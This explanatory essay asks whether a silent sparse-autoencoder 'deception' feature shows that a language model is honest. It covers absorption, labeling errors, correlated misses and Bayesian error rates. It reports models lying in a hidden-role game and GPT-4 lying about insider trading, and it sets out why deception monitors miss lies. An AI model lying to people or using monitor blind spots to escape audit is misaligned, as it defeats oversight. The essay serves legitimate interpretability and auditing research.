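# Silence of a labeled feature as evidence that a model lacks a mental state

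## What a labeled feature is and what it means for one to stay silent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a language model into separate units, called features. Each feature carries a short label, such as "deception" or "legal text", which describes the kind of passage that makes it fire. These labels may give people who audit AI models evidence beyond what a model writes. If a feature labeled "deception" fires while the model answers a question, the auditor has a reason to examine the answer more closely. If the feature stays silent, meaning that it does not fire, that may not be enough to rule out deception.

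DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, describe a case in which that conclusion looks wrong. They adapted a party game of hidden loyalties and gave language models a transcript that stopped when the model had to respond to the other players' demand that it declare its party. The model is secretly the Fascist leader, and the game has a rule against lying that nobody enforces. All 38 models in the study lied at least once. Gemma 2, an open model from Google, answered, "Let me be unequivocally clear: I am a Liberal." The researchers then examined Gemma 2's features using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not activate during most of the lies. Only one of the features they expected to activate did so reliably, and its label concerned secrecy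 in interactions. An auditor who checked only "deception and betrayal" would have missed most of the lies.

DeLeeuw and colleagues ran a pilot study with no compute budget and few trials per model, and they prompted the models to play ruthlessly to win. They define deception by the output, without assuming anything about what the model believes. The case therefore establishes that the features were silent during a false statement, but not whether Gemma 2 was in an internal state that could be called deceit. Some of the silent readings are weaker evidence still, because they come from transcripts in which a different model, GPT-4, lied about insider trading, so they reflect how Gemma 2 processes another model's lie.

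### Activations, directions and crowding

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for each token. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes as a shared channel to which every layer adds its output.

The usual assumption about these numbers is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations (the linear representation hypothesis). When the concept is present, the model adds a vector in that direction, and a longer vector means the concept is more strongly or more certainly present. One can read off the concept by projecting the activation onto that direction.

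Single neurons would be a simpler thing to read, but they have often looked like a muddle. Bricken and colleagues, in a 2023 paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describe one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Zhao sets out the arithmetic. Let concept i have strength xᵢ and a direction wᵢ of length one, and let the activation h be the sum of all the xᵢwᵢ. Projecting h onto wᵢ gives

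⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ xⱼ

The first term is the value we want, and the rest is cross-talk. A plane can hold only two directions at right angles, but it can hold five spaced 72 degrees apart. With that spacing, a concept at strength 1 adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbor. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more directions with far smaller overlaps. The cross-talk stays tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once.

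Both ideas are now in dispute. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths, which is hard to reconcile with each direction representing one concept. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its evidence for superposition, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one modern language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. By contrast, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still start from neurons that mix several features.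 Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If Linsefors is right, the original reason for using SAEs still holds in the residual stream, where many of the Gemma Scope dictionaries operate. If the stronger critics are right, SAEs were designed around a mistaken view of how models represent concepts, which is, if anything, a reason to trust a feature's silence less.

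### How a sparse autoencoder produces a zero

An SAE takes an activation a and computes two things. In the notation of Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns the activation into a much longer list f, with one entry per feature. The function σ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a variant of it. The second line, the decoder, approximately reconstructs the activation. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up these directions, each weighted by its entry in f.

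For a single feature j, the encoder computes fⱼ = σ(wⱼ · a + bⱼ), where wⱼ is the feature's row of W_enc. If σ is a ReLU, fⱼ is zero exactly when wⱼ · a ≤ −bⱼ. A zero therefore means that the score wⱼ · a did not exceed a cutoff learned in training. The activation a may still contain some of the feature's direction.

The TopK rule also produces zeros, because it keeps the k largest values and sets all the others to zero. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) applies this rule at evaluation time even to SAEs that may have been trained with a different rule. Under TopK, a "deception" feature can be zero merely because k other features had larger values on the same token.

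Training adjusts the weights to minimize a loss, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives in its common form:

E[ ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁ ]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature activations multiplied by a constant λ. A short calculation shows what the penalty does to a weak signal. Let r be the part of the activation that the other features leave unexplained, and let dⱼ be feature j's decoder direction, with length one. Switching feature j on at strength fⱼ changes the loss by

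fⱼ² − 2fⱼ(r · dⱼ) + λfⱼ

This reduces the loss for some positive fⱼ, but only if r · dⱼ exceeds λ/2. Otherwise, the code with the lowest loss leaves the feature off, even if part of its direction is present. A real encoder only approximates that code. The condition also fails when another feature already covers the direction. This drives absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific feature has taken over its direction.

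The loss has no term for deception or any other concept. Training produces features that can reconstruct activations on the training text using few features at a time. Zhao points out that if two concepts always occur together in that text, no objective of this kind can reliably separate them, and concludes that an SAE provides a useful coordinate system rather than the one true set of features.

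The resulting dictionary is the full set of features in one trained SAE. Its width is the number of features it has, and its L0 is the number active on an average token. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) worked with a Gemma Scope dictionary of width one million and L0 107. On an average token, about one in ten thousand of its features fires and the rest are silent, meaning they read zero. The L0 also reflects how the builders tuned the SAE. In tests on features that detect a word's first letter, Chanin and colleagues found that features in dictionaries with a low L0 tended to fire wrongly less often but miss many cases, and that the reverse tended to hold at a high L0.

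### Where labels come from

After training, a feature has only a number. "Deception and betrayal", for example, is feature 14971 in the dictionary that DeLeeuw and colleagues used. To name features, researchers run a large body of text through the model, record where each feature fires, and collect excerpts, usually those with the strongest activations. They then ask a language model to describe what the excerpts have in common. To test the description, they have a second language model use it to predict the feature's activations on new text. For their study, Tian and colleagues searched two million tokens and kept fifteen excerpts per feature, including the ten with the strongest activations, each with ten tokens of context on either side.

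Such a collection of excerpts shows, in their words, "what a feature does but not what it fails to do". Suppose every excerpt for some feature is a harmful request. The label "harmful requests" then describes the excerpts fairly, but we can't tell from them whether the feature fires on all harmful requests or on one in ten, because the requests it missed never entered the collection. The excerpts give evidence of how often the concept is present when the feature fires, but an auditor looking at a silent feature needs to know its sensitivity, which is how often it fires when the concept is present. Researchers have to measure sensitivity separately, and it can be poor even for features that are easy to interpret.

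Labels can also be too broad. In preliminary trials, Tian and colleagues asked a language model to write new texts resembling a feature's excerpts, and found that adding the automated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After inspecting samples, they attributed this to descriptions that were sometimes too general. A feature that tracks scenes of betrayal in novels could easily be labeled "deception and betrayal", but there would be no reason to expect it to fire on a false claim about party membership.

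The dictionary is therefore an instrument that researchers fit to a model, with its own errors, and not part of the model itself. Gemma 2 does not use f in its ordinary operation, and it computes the same answer whether or not anyone attaches an SAE. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls such feature spaces "a learned proxy" and prefers to study neurons for that reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), named after a brain-imaging experiment in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, notes that SAEs are among the methods that can produce plausible-looking explanations of randomly initialized networks, which have not learned anything. It recommends treating every such explanation as a statistical estimate with an uncertainty attached. Its examples are all false alarms, but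 the advice applies equally when a feature's activation is zero.

### Three senses of silence

"The feature was silent" can mean three things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

- **Silence at one token.** The feature reads zero at a particular token, say the word "Liberal" in Gemma 2's answer. Given how sparse dictionaries are, this is the expected reading for nearly any feature on nearly any word.
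- **Silence over a transcript.** The feature reads zero at every token examined. This is a much stronger statement, though its content depends on which tokens the auditor included.
- **Silence below a flagging threshold.** The feature may fire, but its highest value stays under some level τ that the auditor chose in advance. Raising τ cuts false alarms and lets more real cases through.

A feature that is silent over a whole transcript is also silent at any given token and below any positive threshold. But a feature that is silent at one token may be active at another, and one that stays below a threshold may still be above zero. Auditors may also average a feature's activation over the transcript before comparing it with τ, which can hide a short burst. For example, a feature that reaches 10 on three tokens out of 600 and is zero on the rest has a mean of 0.05.

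Checking too many tokens or too few can mislead. In the party game, the prompt itself contains accusations, suspicion and a reminder that lying is illegal. A "deception" feature might well fire on that material, which the model only reads, and stay at zero on the sentence in which the model lies. Counting the prompt would then hide the feature's silence during the lie. Counting only the answer could miss an earlier point at which the model settled on the lie, such as in a written chain of reasoning.

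### The inference in five premises

Whichever sense the auditor has in mind, the argument has the same shape. If the model were deceiving, the feature would fire; it did not fire; so the model is not deceiving. The logic is valid, and the trouble lies in the opening conditional, which holds only if five things are true:

1. A deceiving model represents its act as deception.
2. It does so at the layer and tokens that the auditor examines.
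3. The dictionary has a feature for that representation.
4. The feature fires in this context.
5. The label correctly describes what the feature tracks.

The first premise is only about the model, so better SAEs would not make it true. Gemma 2 might represent its false claim as a move in a game or as keeping a secret. The one feature that fired reliably is about secrecy, which is consistent with the second possibility but doesn't establish it.

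The second premise concerns where the auditor looks. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compared SAE features under instructions to be truthful and instructions to deceive. At layer 16, a feature that best separated the two conditions was active almost exclusively under truthful instructions. At layer 32, the feature fired on deceptive inputs instead. An auditor who only checks whether a feature switches on at layer 16 could miss the deception, because the sign of it there was a feature switching off. The models were following instructions to deceive, however, so the features may track the instruction rather than the deceit. Examining every layer takes a lot of computation, and studies often examine fewer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) extracted SAE features at a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through Gemma-2-27B, for lack of computing power.

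Premises three and four are about the dictionary, which may have no unit for the representation in question, or may have one that fires in other contexts but not in this one.

The fifth premise links the feature the auditor checked to the representation described in the first four. Another result from DeLeeuw and colleagues shows that this link can be weak. Using a set of insider-trading prompts, they ranked a Llama model's features by how well each separated responses that made the illegal trade from refusals. The top features had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Securities market regulation", which don't mention dishonesty. These features may respond to the trade itself rather than to deception, but an auditor who searched the labels for "deception" would not have found them.

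DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the features that stayed silent in the party game did so either because the automatic labels are inadequate or because strategic deception arises from computations spread too widely for single features to capture. The first explanation would make premise five false, and the second would make premise three false. Their readings are consistent with both explanations, and also with a failure of premise one, two or four.

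## How much an absent signal can prove

An auditor who doubts even one of the five premises can't conclude from silence that a model was honest. Silence may still make deception less probable, and then the question is by how much. Philosophers and statisticians have debated the same question in other fields, often by arguing about the slogan "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence".

Taken literally, the slogan is false. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, sets out the reason, which comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let h be a hypothesis and let e be evidence for it, meaning that e is more probable if h is true than if h is false. Since the probabilities of e and not-e add up to one in either case, not-e must be less probable if h is true:

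P(e | h) > P(e | ¬h) if and only if P(¬e | h) < P(¬e | ¬h)

An auditor who treats the firing of a "deception" feature as evidence of deception must also treat its silence as some evidence of honesty.

This settles which way the evidence points but not how strong it is. Sober's example is a fossil intermediate in form between two living species. If finding one supports the view that the species share an ancestor, then failing to find one counts against it. But most animals leave no fossil, and expeditions miss many of the fossils that exist, so an expedition could easily find nothing even if the species do share an ancestor. Sober therefore reads the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" charitably, as the claim that absence of evidence is in many cases only very weak evidence of absence.

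Strevens suggests a different reading of the slogan, on which absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence, meaning evidence whose strength researchers can agree on. Consider the simpler question of whether the intermediate form ever existed. If it never did, nobody will find its fossil. If it did, the chance of finding nothing depends on where the animals lived, how often their remains fossilized and whether the expedition dug in the right place, and experts may estimate all of these very differently. They disagree just as much about the chance of finding a fossil, but this hardly matters if one is found, because a fossil is impossible if the form never existed, so any chance above zero makes the find decisive. Strevens admits that this reading leads to "a rather extreme doctrine", on which no amount of fruitless searching is scientific evidence of absence unless the search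 covers everything, and offers it as an interpretation of the slogan rather than a defense.

The extreme doctrine is hard to accept, but the worry behind it applies to features. An auditor can run a "deception" feature over honest transcripts and count how often it stays silent. How often it stays silent when a model deceives depends on the five premises, which people dispute. Suppose the feature fires on a deceiving model only if all five hold. An auditor who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 0.8⁵, or about a 33% chance that all five hold. A colleague who gives each one 95% gets about 77%.

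### Searches that find nothing

Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that an empty search can count against a hypothesis, and they list the assumptions the proof needs. Their example is a person who has found no good argument for the existence of God. They assume that:

- the person is unsure how many good arguments exist;
- God's existence is more probable the more of them there are;
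- a search is less likely to come up empty the more of them there are;
- for someone who already knew the number, the outcome of the search would be irrelevant to whether God exists.

The second and third relations may be constant over some ranges, but both must change between at least two numbers that the person considers possible. The empty search then lowers the probability that God exists.

The same proof applies to a search through a model's features if we replace arguments with internal traces of deception. The last assumption is the doubtful one, because an honest model may also contain traces of the concept, for instance when it reads a story about a liar. If those traces are easier to find than the ones that accompany a real lie, a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence of honesty than the proof suggests, and could even be evidence of deception.

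Eva and Hartmann also warn against applying such arguments to only one side of a question, since a person who has found no argument for God's existence may have found none against it either. Likewise, an auditor who reports that a "deception" feature is silent should check whether features that usually accompany truthful answers are silent too.

An absent signal is also stronger evidence when the record being searched is complete. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, discuss a traveler who wants to know whether the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle stops at Hatfield. If Hatfield is not in the timetable, the traveler can conclude that the train does not stop there, because a timetable lists every stop. An SAE's dictionary is not guaranteed to include everything the model represents.

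### Two error rates

Two numbers determine how much a feature's silence is worth. Let s be its sensitivity to the mental state, the share of deceiving transcripts in which it fires. Let f be its false-positive rate, the share of honest transcripts in which it fires anyway. (From here on, f is this rate and no longer a list of feature activations.) Bayes' theorem gives the odds of deception after an observation:

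odds after = likelihood ratio × odds before

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the model is deceiving than if it is honest. A deceiving model makes the feature fire with probability s and an honest one with probability f. Silence has the remaining probability in each case, so the two ratios are:

fires: s / f

silent: (1 − s) / (1 − f)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were. Suppose that s = 0.4 and f = 0.02, and that one transcript in ten is deceptive. The ratio is 20 when the feature fires and 0.61 when it is silent. In 1,000 transcripts, the expected counts are:

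| | Deceiving | Honest | Share deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 40 | 18 | 69% |
| Feature silent | 60 | 882 | 6.4% |

Firing raises the probability of deception from 10% to about 69%, while silence lowers it only to about 6.4%. The average probability over all 1,000 transcripts has to stay at 10%, and the feature fires on 58 of them, so a small fall on each of the other 942 offsets the large rise on those 58.

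Reducing false positives would barely help. If f were zero, firing would prove deception, but silence would still have a likelihood ratio of 0.6 and leave the probability of deception at 6.25%. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019) reports a medical convention in which a ratio below 0.1 is strong evidence that a patient does not have a condition, and a ratio between 0.2 and 0.5 is weak evidence. The feature's ratio of 0.61 falls short of weak evidence by that standard. With f at 0.02, the feature would need a sensitivity above 0.90 for its silence to count as strong evidence.

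The two auditors who disagreed about the premises share the same prior and false-positive rate. If the feature is silent, the more doubtful auditor puts the probability of the mental state at 7.1% and the more confident one puts it at 2.5%. If the feature fires, their estimates are 65% and 81%. Both would look into a transcript where it fires, but they might well disagree about whether it is safe to ignore one where it is silent.

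It is easy to make silence look better than this. After a silent reading in the example, the model is honest with probability 93.6%, which is higher than the 69% probability of deception after the feature fires. But honesty was already at 90% before anyone looked. Hahn and colleagues derive the condition under which the conclusion from a positive result is the more certain of the two. With h as the prior probability of the state, it is:

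h² s(1 − s) > (1 − h)² f(1 − f)

At a prior of 10%, the example fails this condition because honesty was more likely than deception from the start. At a prior of 50%, the condition depends only on the error rates, and it reduces to s + f < 1 for any feature that fires more often on deception than on honesty. Whatever the prior, the same inequality determines whether firing or silence has the likelihood ratio proportionally further from 1.

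### When silence is the stronger evidence

The sum s + f can exceed 1. A feature with s = 0.99 and f = 0.3, for example, has a likelihood ratio of 3.3 when it fires and 0.014 when it is silent. If the prior probability of deception is 10%, firing raises it only to about 27%, while silence lowers it to about 0.16%. An auditor could clear a transcript because this feature stayed silent, but would waste a lot of time investigating false alarms.

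Lowering the flagging threshold can catch lies that a higher threshold misses, but only if the feature activates at least faintly during them. If its activation is exactly zero throughout a lie, no threshold will detect that lie.

High sensitivity alone does not make a feature's silence good evidence that a mental state is absent. Medical students learn the rule "SNOUT", which stands for a Sensitive test that, when Negative, rules OUT the disease. Baeyens and colleagues object that the rule leaves out the test's false positive rate and how common the disease is. If a feature fires on 90% of deceiving transcripts and also on 90% of honest ones, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no evidence about whether the model is deceiving.

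In astronomy, absence can be easier to establish than presence. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, imagines a telescope that never misses a biosignature, a chemical sign of life. Nobody knows how often lifeless chemistry produces the same sign. If astronomers assume nothing about that rate, they need at least about 10,000 planets before any result could be strong evidence of life (a likelihood ratio above 10). If no planet shows the sign, as few as nine planets can provide strong evidence that life produced it on none of them, though a different prior raises the number to 32. Someone auditing a model tends to have the opposite problem, because there is plenty of honest text for estimating f but there are few certain cases of deception for estimating s.

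### Why ten silent features may be no better than one

Checking several weak features gives stronger evidence than checking one only if they don't all miss the same cases. Suppose ten features each have sensitivity s = 0.4. If they miss independently, all ten miss the same deception with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, so their joint silence would be strong evidence against deception. If they all miss the same cases, that probability is still 0.6.

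Independence means that, among deceiving transcripts, the silence of one feature doesn't make the silence of another more likely. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls this a strong assumption even for pairs of medical tests. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when the assumption fails in the usual direction, the second test is less sensitive among the people the first test missed, who are the people the second test was meant to catch.

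Features from the same dictionary may all miss the same mental state because they are computed from the same activations at the same layer and were labeled by the same procedure. If a deceiving model represents its lie as a move in a game, every feature that tracks deception as such may stay silent. The three deception-related features were silent during most of the party-game lies, as one would expect if they all failed for the same reason, though this does not prove that they did.

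Even an occasional shared failure limits what repetition can achieve. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, give an example from cryptography. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so k repetitions should all accept it with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. But a memory error in the computer can make the program accept everything. If that fault has probability p, the chance of accepting a composite number is

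4⁻ᵏ(1 − p) + p

which never falls below p, however often the test runs. Gunn and colleagues put p at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for code that has been in memory for a month. That sounds negligible, but it is far above the 2⁻¹²⁸ that cryptographers aim for.

The same formula works for features. Suppose that in 20% of deceptions a shared blind spot silences all ten features, and that in the other 80% each feature independently fails to fire half the time. Each feature alone still has s = 0.4. The table compares this case with the two extremes. It again uses a prior of 10%, and it uses independent false positives at 2% per feature, so all ten features stay silent on an honest transcript with probability 0.82.

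| How the ten features miss | Chance that all ten miss a deception | Probability of deception if all ten are silent |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.006 | 0.08% |
| Shared blind spot in 20% of deceptions | 0.20 | 2.7% |
| Always together | 0.60 | 7.5% |

In the middle case, the tenth feature adds almost nothing. If a deceiving model has not set off the first nine, the tenth has about a 0.4% chance of detecting it, because the silence is by then almost certainly due to the blind spot. The last row is slightly worse than the 6.4% for a single silent feature. Ten features that all miss the same cases detect no more deception than one, but an honest transcript is more likely to set off at least one of them, so complete silence is slightly weaker evidence of honesty.

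### Patients who follow commands while the scan shows nothing

All these calculations need a value for s, which we can't get by counting silent readings without knowing which are misses. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023) describes the same difficulty in the search for life. A survey that finds nothing on the surface of Mars may have missed organisms deep underground, and without a sample of alien life nobody can reliably estimate how often such surveys miss. Neurologists who look for hidden awareness after brain injury can estimate their tests' misses more reliably, because some of their patients visibly have the ability the test is meant to detect.

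Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centers. Staff gave them commands such as "imagine playing tennis" while recording their brain activity with functional MRI (fMRI), EEG or both. Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded on a recording, which means that some patients who appear unresponsive can follow instructions. But of the other 112 patients, who did visibly follow commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside, 69 (62%) showed no response on fMRI or EEG.

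A blank recording from an unresponsive patient may mean that the patient is unaware or that the test missed the awareness. For a patient who can move a hand on request, the second explanation is much more likely. Of the 112 patients who could do this, 69 had blank recordings, a miss rate of about 62%, so the sensitivity was about 0.38. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.47. The feature in the worked example, with a sensitivity of 0.4, is about as sensitive as these tests were in these patients.

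The figure is low partly because the centers designed their analyses to avoid false positives and accepted more misses in return. *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms* describes how to measure the false-positive rate by running published EEG analyses on recordings from patients who received no study command, so that every positive is false.

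Among the patients who followed commands, fMRI alone missed 22 of 32 and EEG alone missed 29 of 37. In patients who had both tests, the two together missed 18 of 43, or 42%. If the tests missed patients independently at their single-test rates, both would miss about 54%, so there is no sign that the two methods share a large blind spot. The comparison is rough because patients were not randomly assigned to the tests, but it gives some reason to think that adding a different kind of test helps more than adding another of the same kind.

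*From detection to decision* goes further, concluding that a negative finding in such patients cannot be interpreted as evidence that consciousness is absent. It lists other possible causes, including poor attention, loss of language, sedatives and technical noise. This is a sensible warning to doctors, but it is too strong as a claim about evidence. If the false-positive rate were 2%, a sensitivity of 0.38 would make a blank recording about 0.63 times as likely in a conscious patient as in an unconscious one, which is weak evidence that consciousness is absent.

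The 62% also depends on which ability one assumes the patients share. Following a command at the bedside can take a single movement, whereas the recorded tasks require minutes of sustained attention. Some of the 69 may have been unable to sustain attention that long, in which case their negative results were accurate for the ability the recording measured. The bedside examination could also take place up to seven days before or after the recording, and these patients' condition fluctuates.

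Testing a method on easy cases can make its miss rate look too low. When the centers tried their methods on healthy volunteers, in groups of 5 to 16, between 70% and 100% responded. Those figures imply a miss rate of at most 30%, about half of what Bodien and colleagues found in patients. Baeyens and colleagues call this kind of error spectrum bias. An auditor could make the same error by measuring a feature's sensitivity on models prompted to lie, then relying on the feature's silence in a model that might be lying without being prompted to.

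## Absorption: general features that switch off when specific ones fire

SAE training can produce a feature that detects its concept in nearly every context but misses it completely in one. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for words that start with S and a specific feature for the word "short". Chanin and colleagues found that only the specific feature fires on "short", even though the word starts with S. They called this absorption because the specific feature takes over the general feature's direction.

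The fourth premise is that the feature fires in the context the auditor is examining. Absorption makes this premise false, and it can do so even if the other four hold.

### Why one merged feature costs less than two

Two concepts form a hierarchy if the specific one, the child, never occurs without the general one, the parent. Let the parent's direction u and the child's direction v be perpendicular unit vectors, and let each concept have strength 1 when present. A token with only the parent has activation u, and a token with both has activation u + v.

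Ideally, the dictionary would have one feature with direction u and another with direction v. On a token with both concepts, each feature would fire at strength 1, and together they would rebuild the activation exactly. The L1 penalty is the sum of the strengths times a constant λ, so here it would be 2λ.

Now replace the child's feature with one that points halfway between u and v. Scaled to length one, its direction is (u + v)/√2. If it fires at strength √2, it contributes

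√2 × (u + v)/√2 = u + v

which is the whole activation, so the parent's feature can stay at zero. The reconstruction is as good as before, and the cost has fallen from 2 to about 1.41.

For this to work, the parent's feature has to switch off whenever the child is present. Changing its encoder row is enough to do this. If the row is u − v instead of u, the feature's score is 1 when the parent occurs alone and 1 − 1 = 0 when the child is also present. The decoder direction is still u. Someone who looked at that direction, or at the excerpts where the feature fires most strongly, would see a clean feature for the parent concept.

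Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which merging can be partial. A parameter δ runs from 0 (two separate features) to 1 (full absorption), and the reconstruction is perfect at every value. If the parent and child occur together on a share q_both of tokens and the parent occurs alone on a share q_alone, the expected penalty is

q_both(2 − δ) + q_alone

which falls as δ rises. Their proof lets the merged feature's decoder direction grow longer than one, so the cost of a shared token drops from 2 to 1 instead of 1.41. In both versions full absorption has the lowest loss, provided the child occurs at all.

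*C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) extends the argument to concepts of unequal strength. If the parent has strength z₁ and the child z₂, the L1 penalty is z₁ + z₂ for separate features and √(z₁² + z₂²) for a merged one, which is smaller whenever both are present. The paper shows that the TopK rule also favors merging, even though it has no L1 penalty, because separate features take up two of the k places on a token while a merged feature takes up one and frees the other for another feature.

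### A toy model with known concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model, so Chanin and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data. They made four concepts, each with its own direction in a 50-dimensional space. One occurred in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each. They then trained an SAE with four features on 100 million samples.

When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made the second concept occur only when the first was present, keeping its frequency at 5% and changing nothing else. The first concept's feature now fired when that concept occurred alone but stayed at zero whenever the second concept was also present. The features for the two unrelated concepts were as accurate as before.

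The miss rate follows from the frequencies. In 1,000 samples, the parent is present in 250, and the child in 50 of those.

| Context | Parent present | Feature fires | Sensitivity to the parent concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Parent with child | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 250 | 200 | 80% |

Suppose that the parent is the mental state of interest, with the same prior (10%) and false-positive rate (2%) as before. With an average sensitivity of s = 0.8, silence lowers the probability of the state to about 2.2%. In the child's context, however, s is zero and the probability after silence is about 10.2%, so silence there is no evidence of absence. An auditor who knew only the average sensitivity might still treat it as fairly good evidence.

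Average sensitivity is even higher when the child is rare. If the child were present in only 1% of the parent's cases, the feature would have a sensitivity of 99% and still miss every case that included the child. A random sample of the parent's cases could easily contain none of those.

Real concepts vary in strength, which weakens absorption. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, its feature fired at 0.22 with the child present, compared with 1.00 without it. A flagging threshold of 0.5 would still count 0.22 as silence. The feature fired at all because the merged feature combines parent and child in a fixed ratio, so the SAE uses the parent's own feature to make small corrections. If the parent's strength dropped to 0.75 while the child's stayed at 1, the parent's feature returned to zero. In another run, the child sometimes occurred without the parent (5% of the time),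 and the parent's feature fired at 0.67 when both were present.

### The word "short" in Gemma 2

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B to name a word's first letter, which has a clear right answer. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to the model's activations with labeled examples. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs they tested matched the probes.

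In one dictionary at layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of S-words it catches with the share of its firings that are correct, is 0.81 out of 1. In a sample prompt, it fired on every S-word except "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of that word, fired instead. A probe still classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it, so information about its first letter was in the activation.

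Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction (1 means identical directions, 0 means perpendicular ones), about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510 would have.

Researchers used two ablation tests, in which they remove part of a model and measure how the output changes, to check whether the model uses the "starts with S" component of feature 1085. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Setting feature 1085 to zero on "short" lowered this measure by more than 6, while no other feature had an effect as large as 0.5. When they took the "starts with S" component out of feature 1085's direction and repeated the ablation, it made no significant difference. The model's answer therefore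 depended on feature 1085, and specifically on its "starts with S" component.

This is strong evidence that feature 6510 was silent because of a fault in the dictionary, not a gap in the model's knowledge. An auditor could easily miss the fault, because a label like "short" doesn't suggest that the feature carries spelling information.

### How often absorption happens

Chanin and colleagues turned this case study into a metric, the absorption rate. For each letter, they:

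1. find the main feature, and add further ones as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03;
2. collect the words on which all of these features are silent but the probe gets the letter right;
3. use an ablation test to find the feature that matters most for spelling each of those words;
4. count the word as absorbed if that feature points at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect beats the next feature's by at least 1.0.

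The rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

This test almost certainly undercounts absorption. It leaves out words on which two or more features share the absorbed direction, and words on which the main feature still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the letter to the position where it will give its answer, so removing a feature at the original word no longer changes the answer. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in the later layers, but they can't show it with this test.

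They found absorption in every SAE they examined, including hundreds of Gemma Scope dictionaries and smaller sets they trained themselves on Llama and Qwen models, some with the TopK rule. Wider dictionaries had higher rates, and so did sparser ones. Rates showed no obvious pattern by layer, and the letters affected varied widely between dictionaries.

A wide dictionary may give auditors separate features for many kinds of deception, but each of those features could also absorb part of the general deception feature. If the resulting blind spots vary between dictionaries as much for deception as they do for letters, an auditor would have to look for them again in each new dictionary.

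### A hypothetical "deception" feature

Chanin and colleagues measured spelling. They mention deceptive behavior only as an example of something an auditor would need a feature to track fully, so the following application is hypothetical.

Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for deception and a specific feature for bluffing in a game. Because every bluff is a deception, training favors merging the two concepts. The "deception" feature might then fire on fraud, forged documents and lies between spouses, and stay at zero on every bluff. The bluffing feature would carry the deception direction, but could easily be labeled something like "poker and board games". The "deception" feature might fire on 95% of the lies in an auditor's broad test set and still miss nearly every lie in the party game that DeLeeuw and colleagues used.

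That would fit what they observed, but so would several other explanations. To test it, one could repeat the procedure used for "short". This would mean training a probe on labeled lies, looking for features that fire during the game and point partly in the probe's direction, and ablating them. If one of them carried the deception direction, the silence of the "deception" feature would be a case of absorption.

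The example could fail in two ways. The SAE's training text may contain too few bluffs for a separate feature to form, and then nothing would absorb the general direction. Or the model may not represent bluffs as deception, in which case the first premise fails and there is no hierarchy in its activations.

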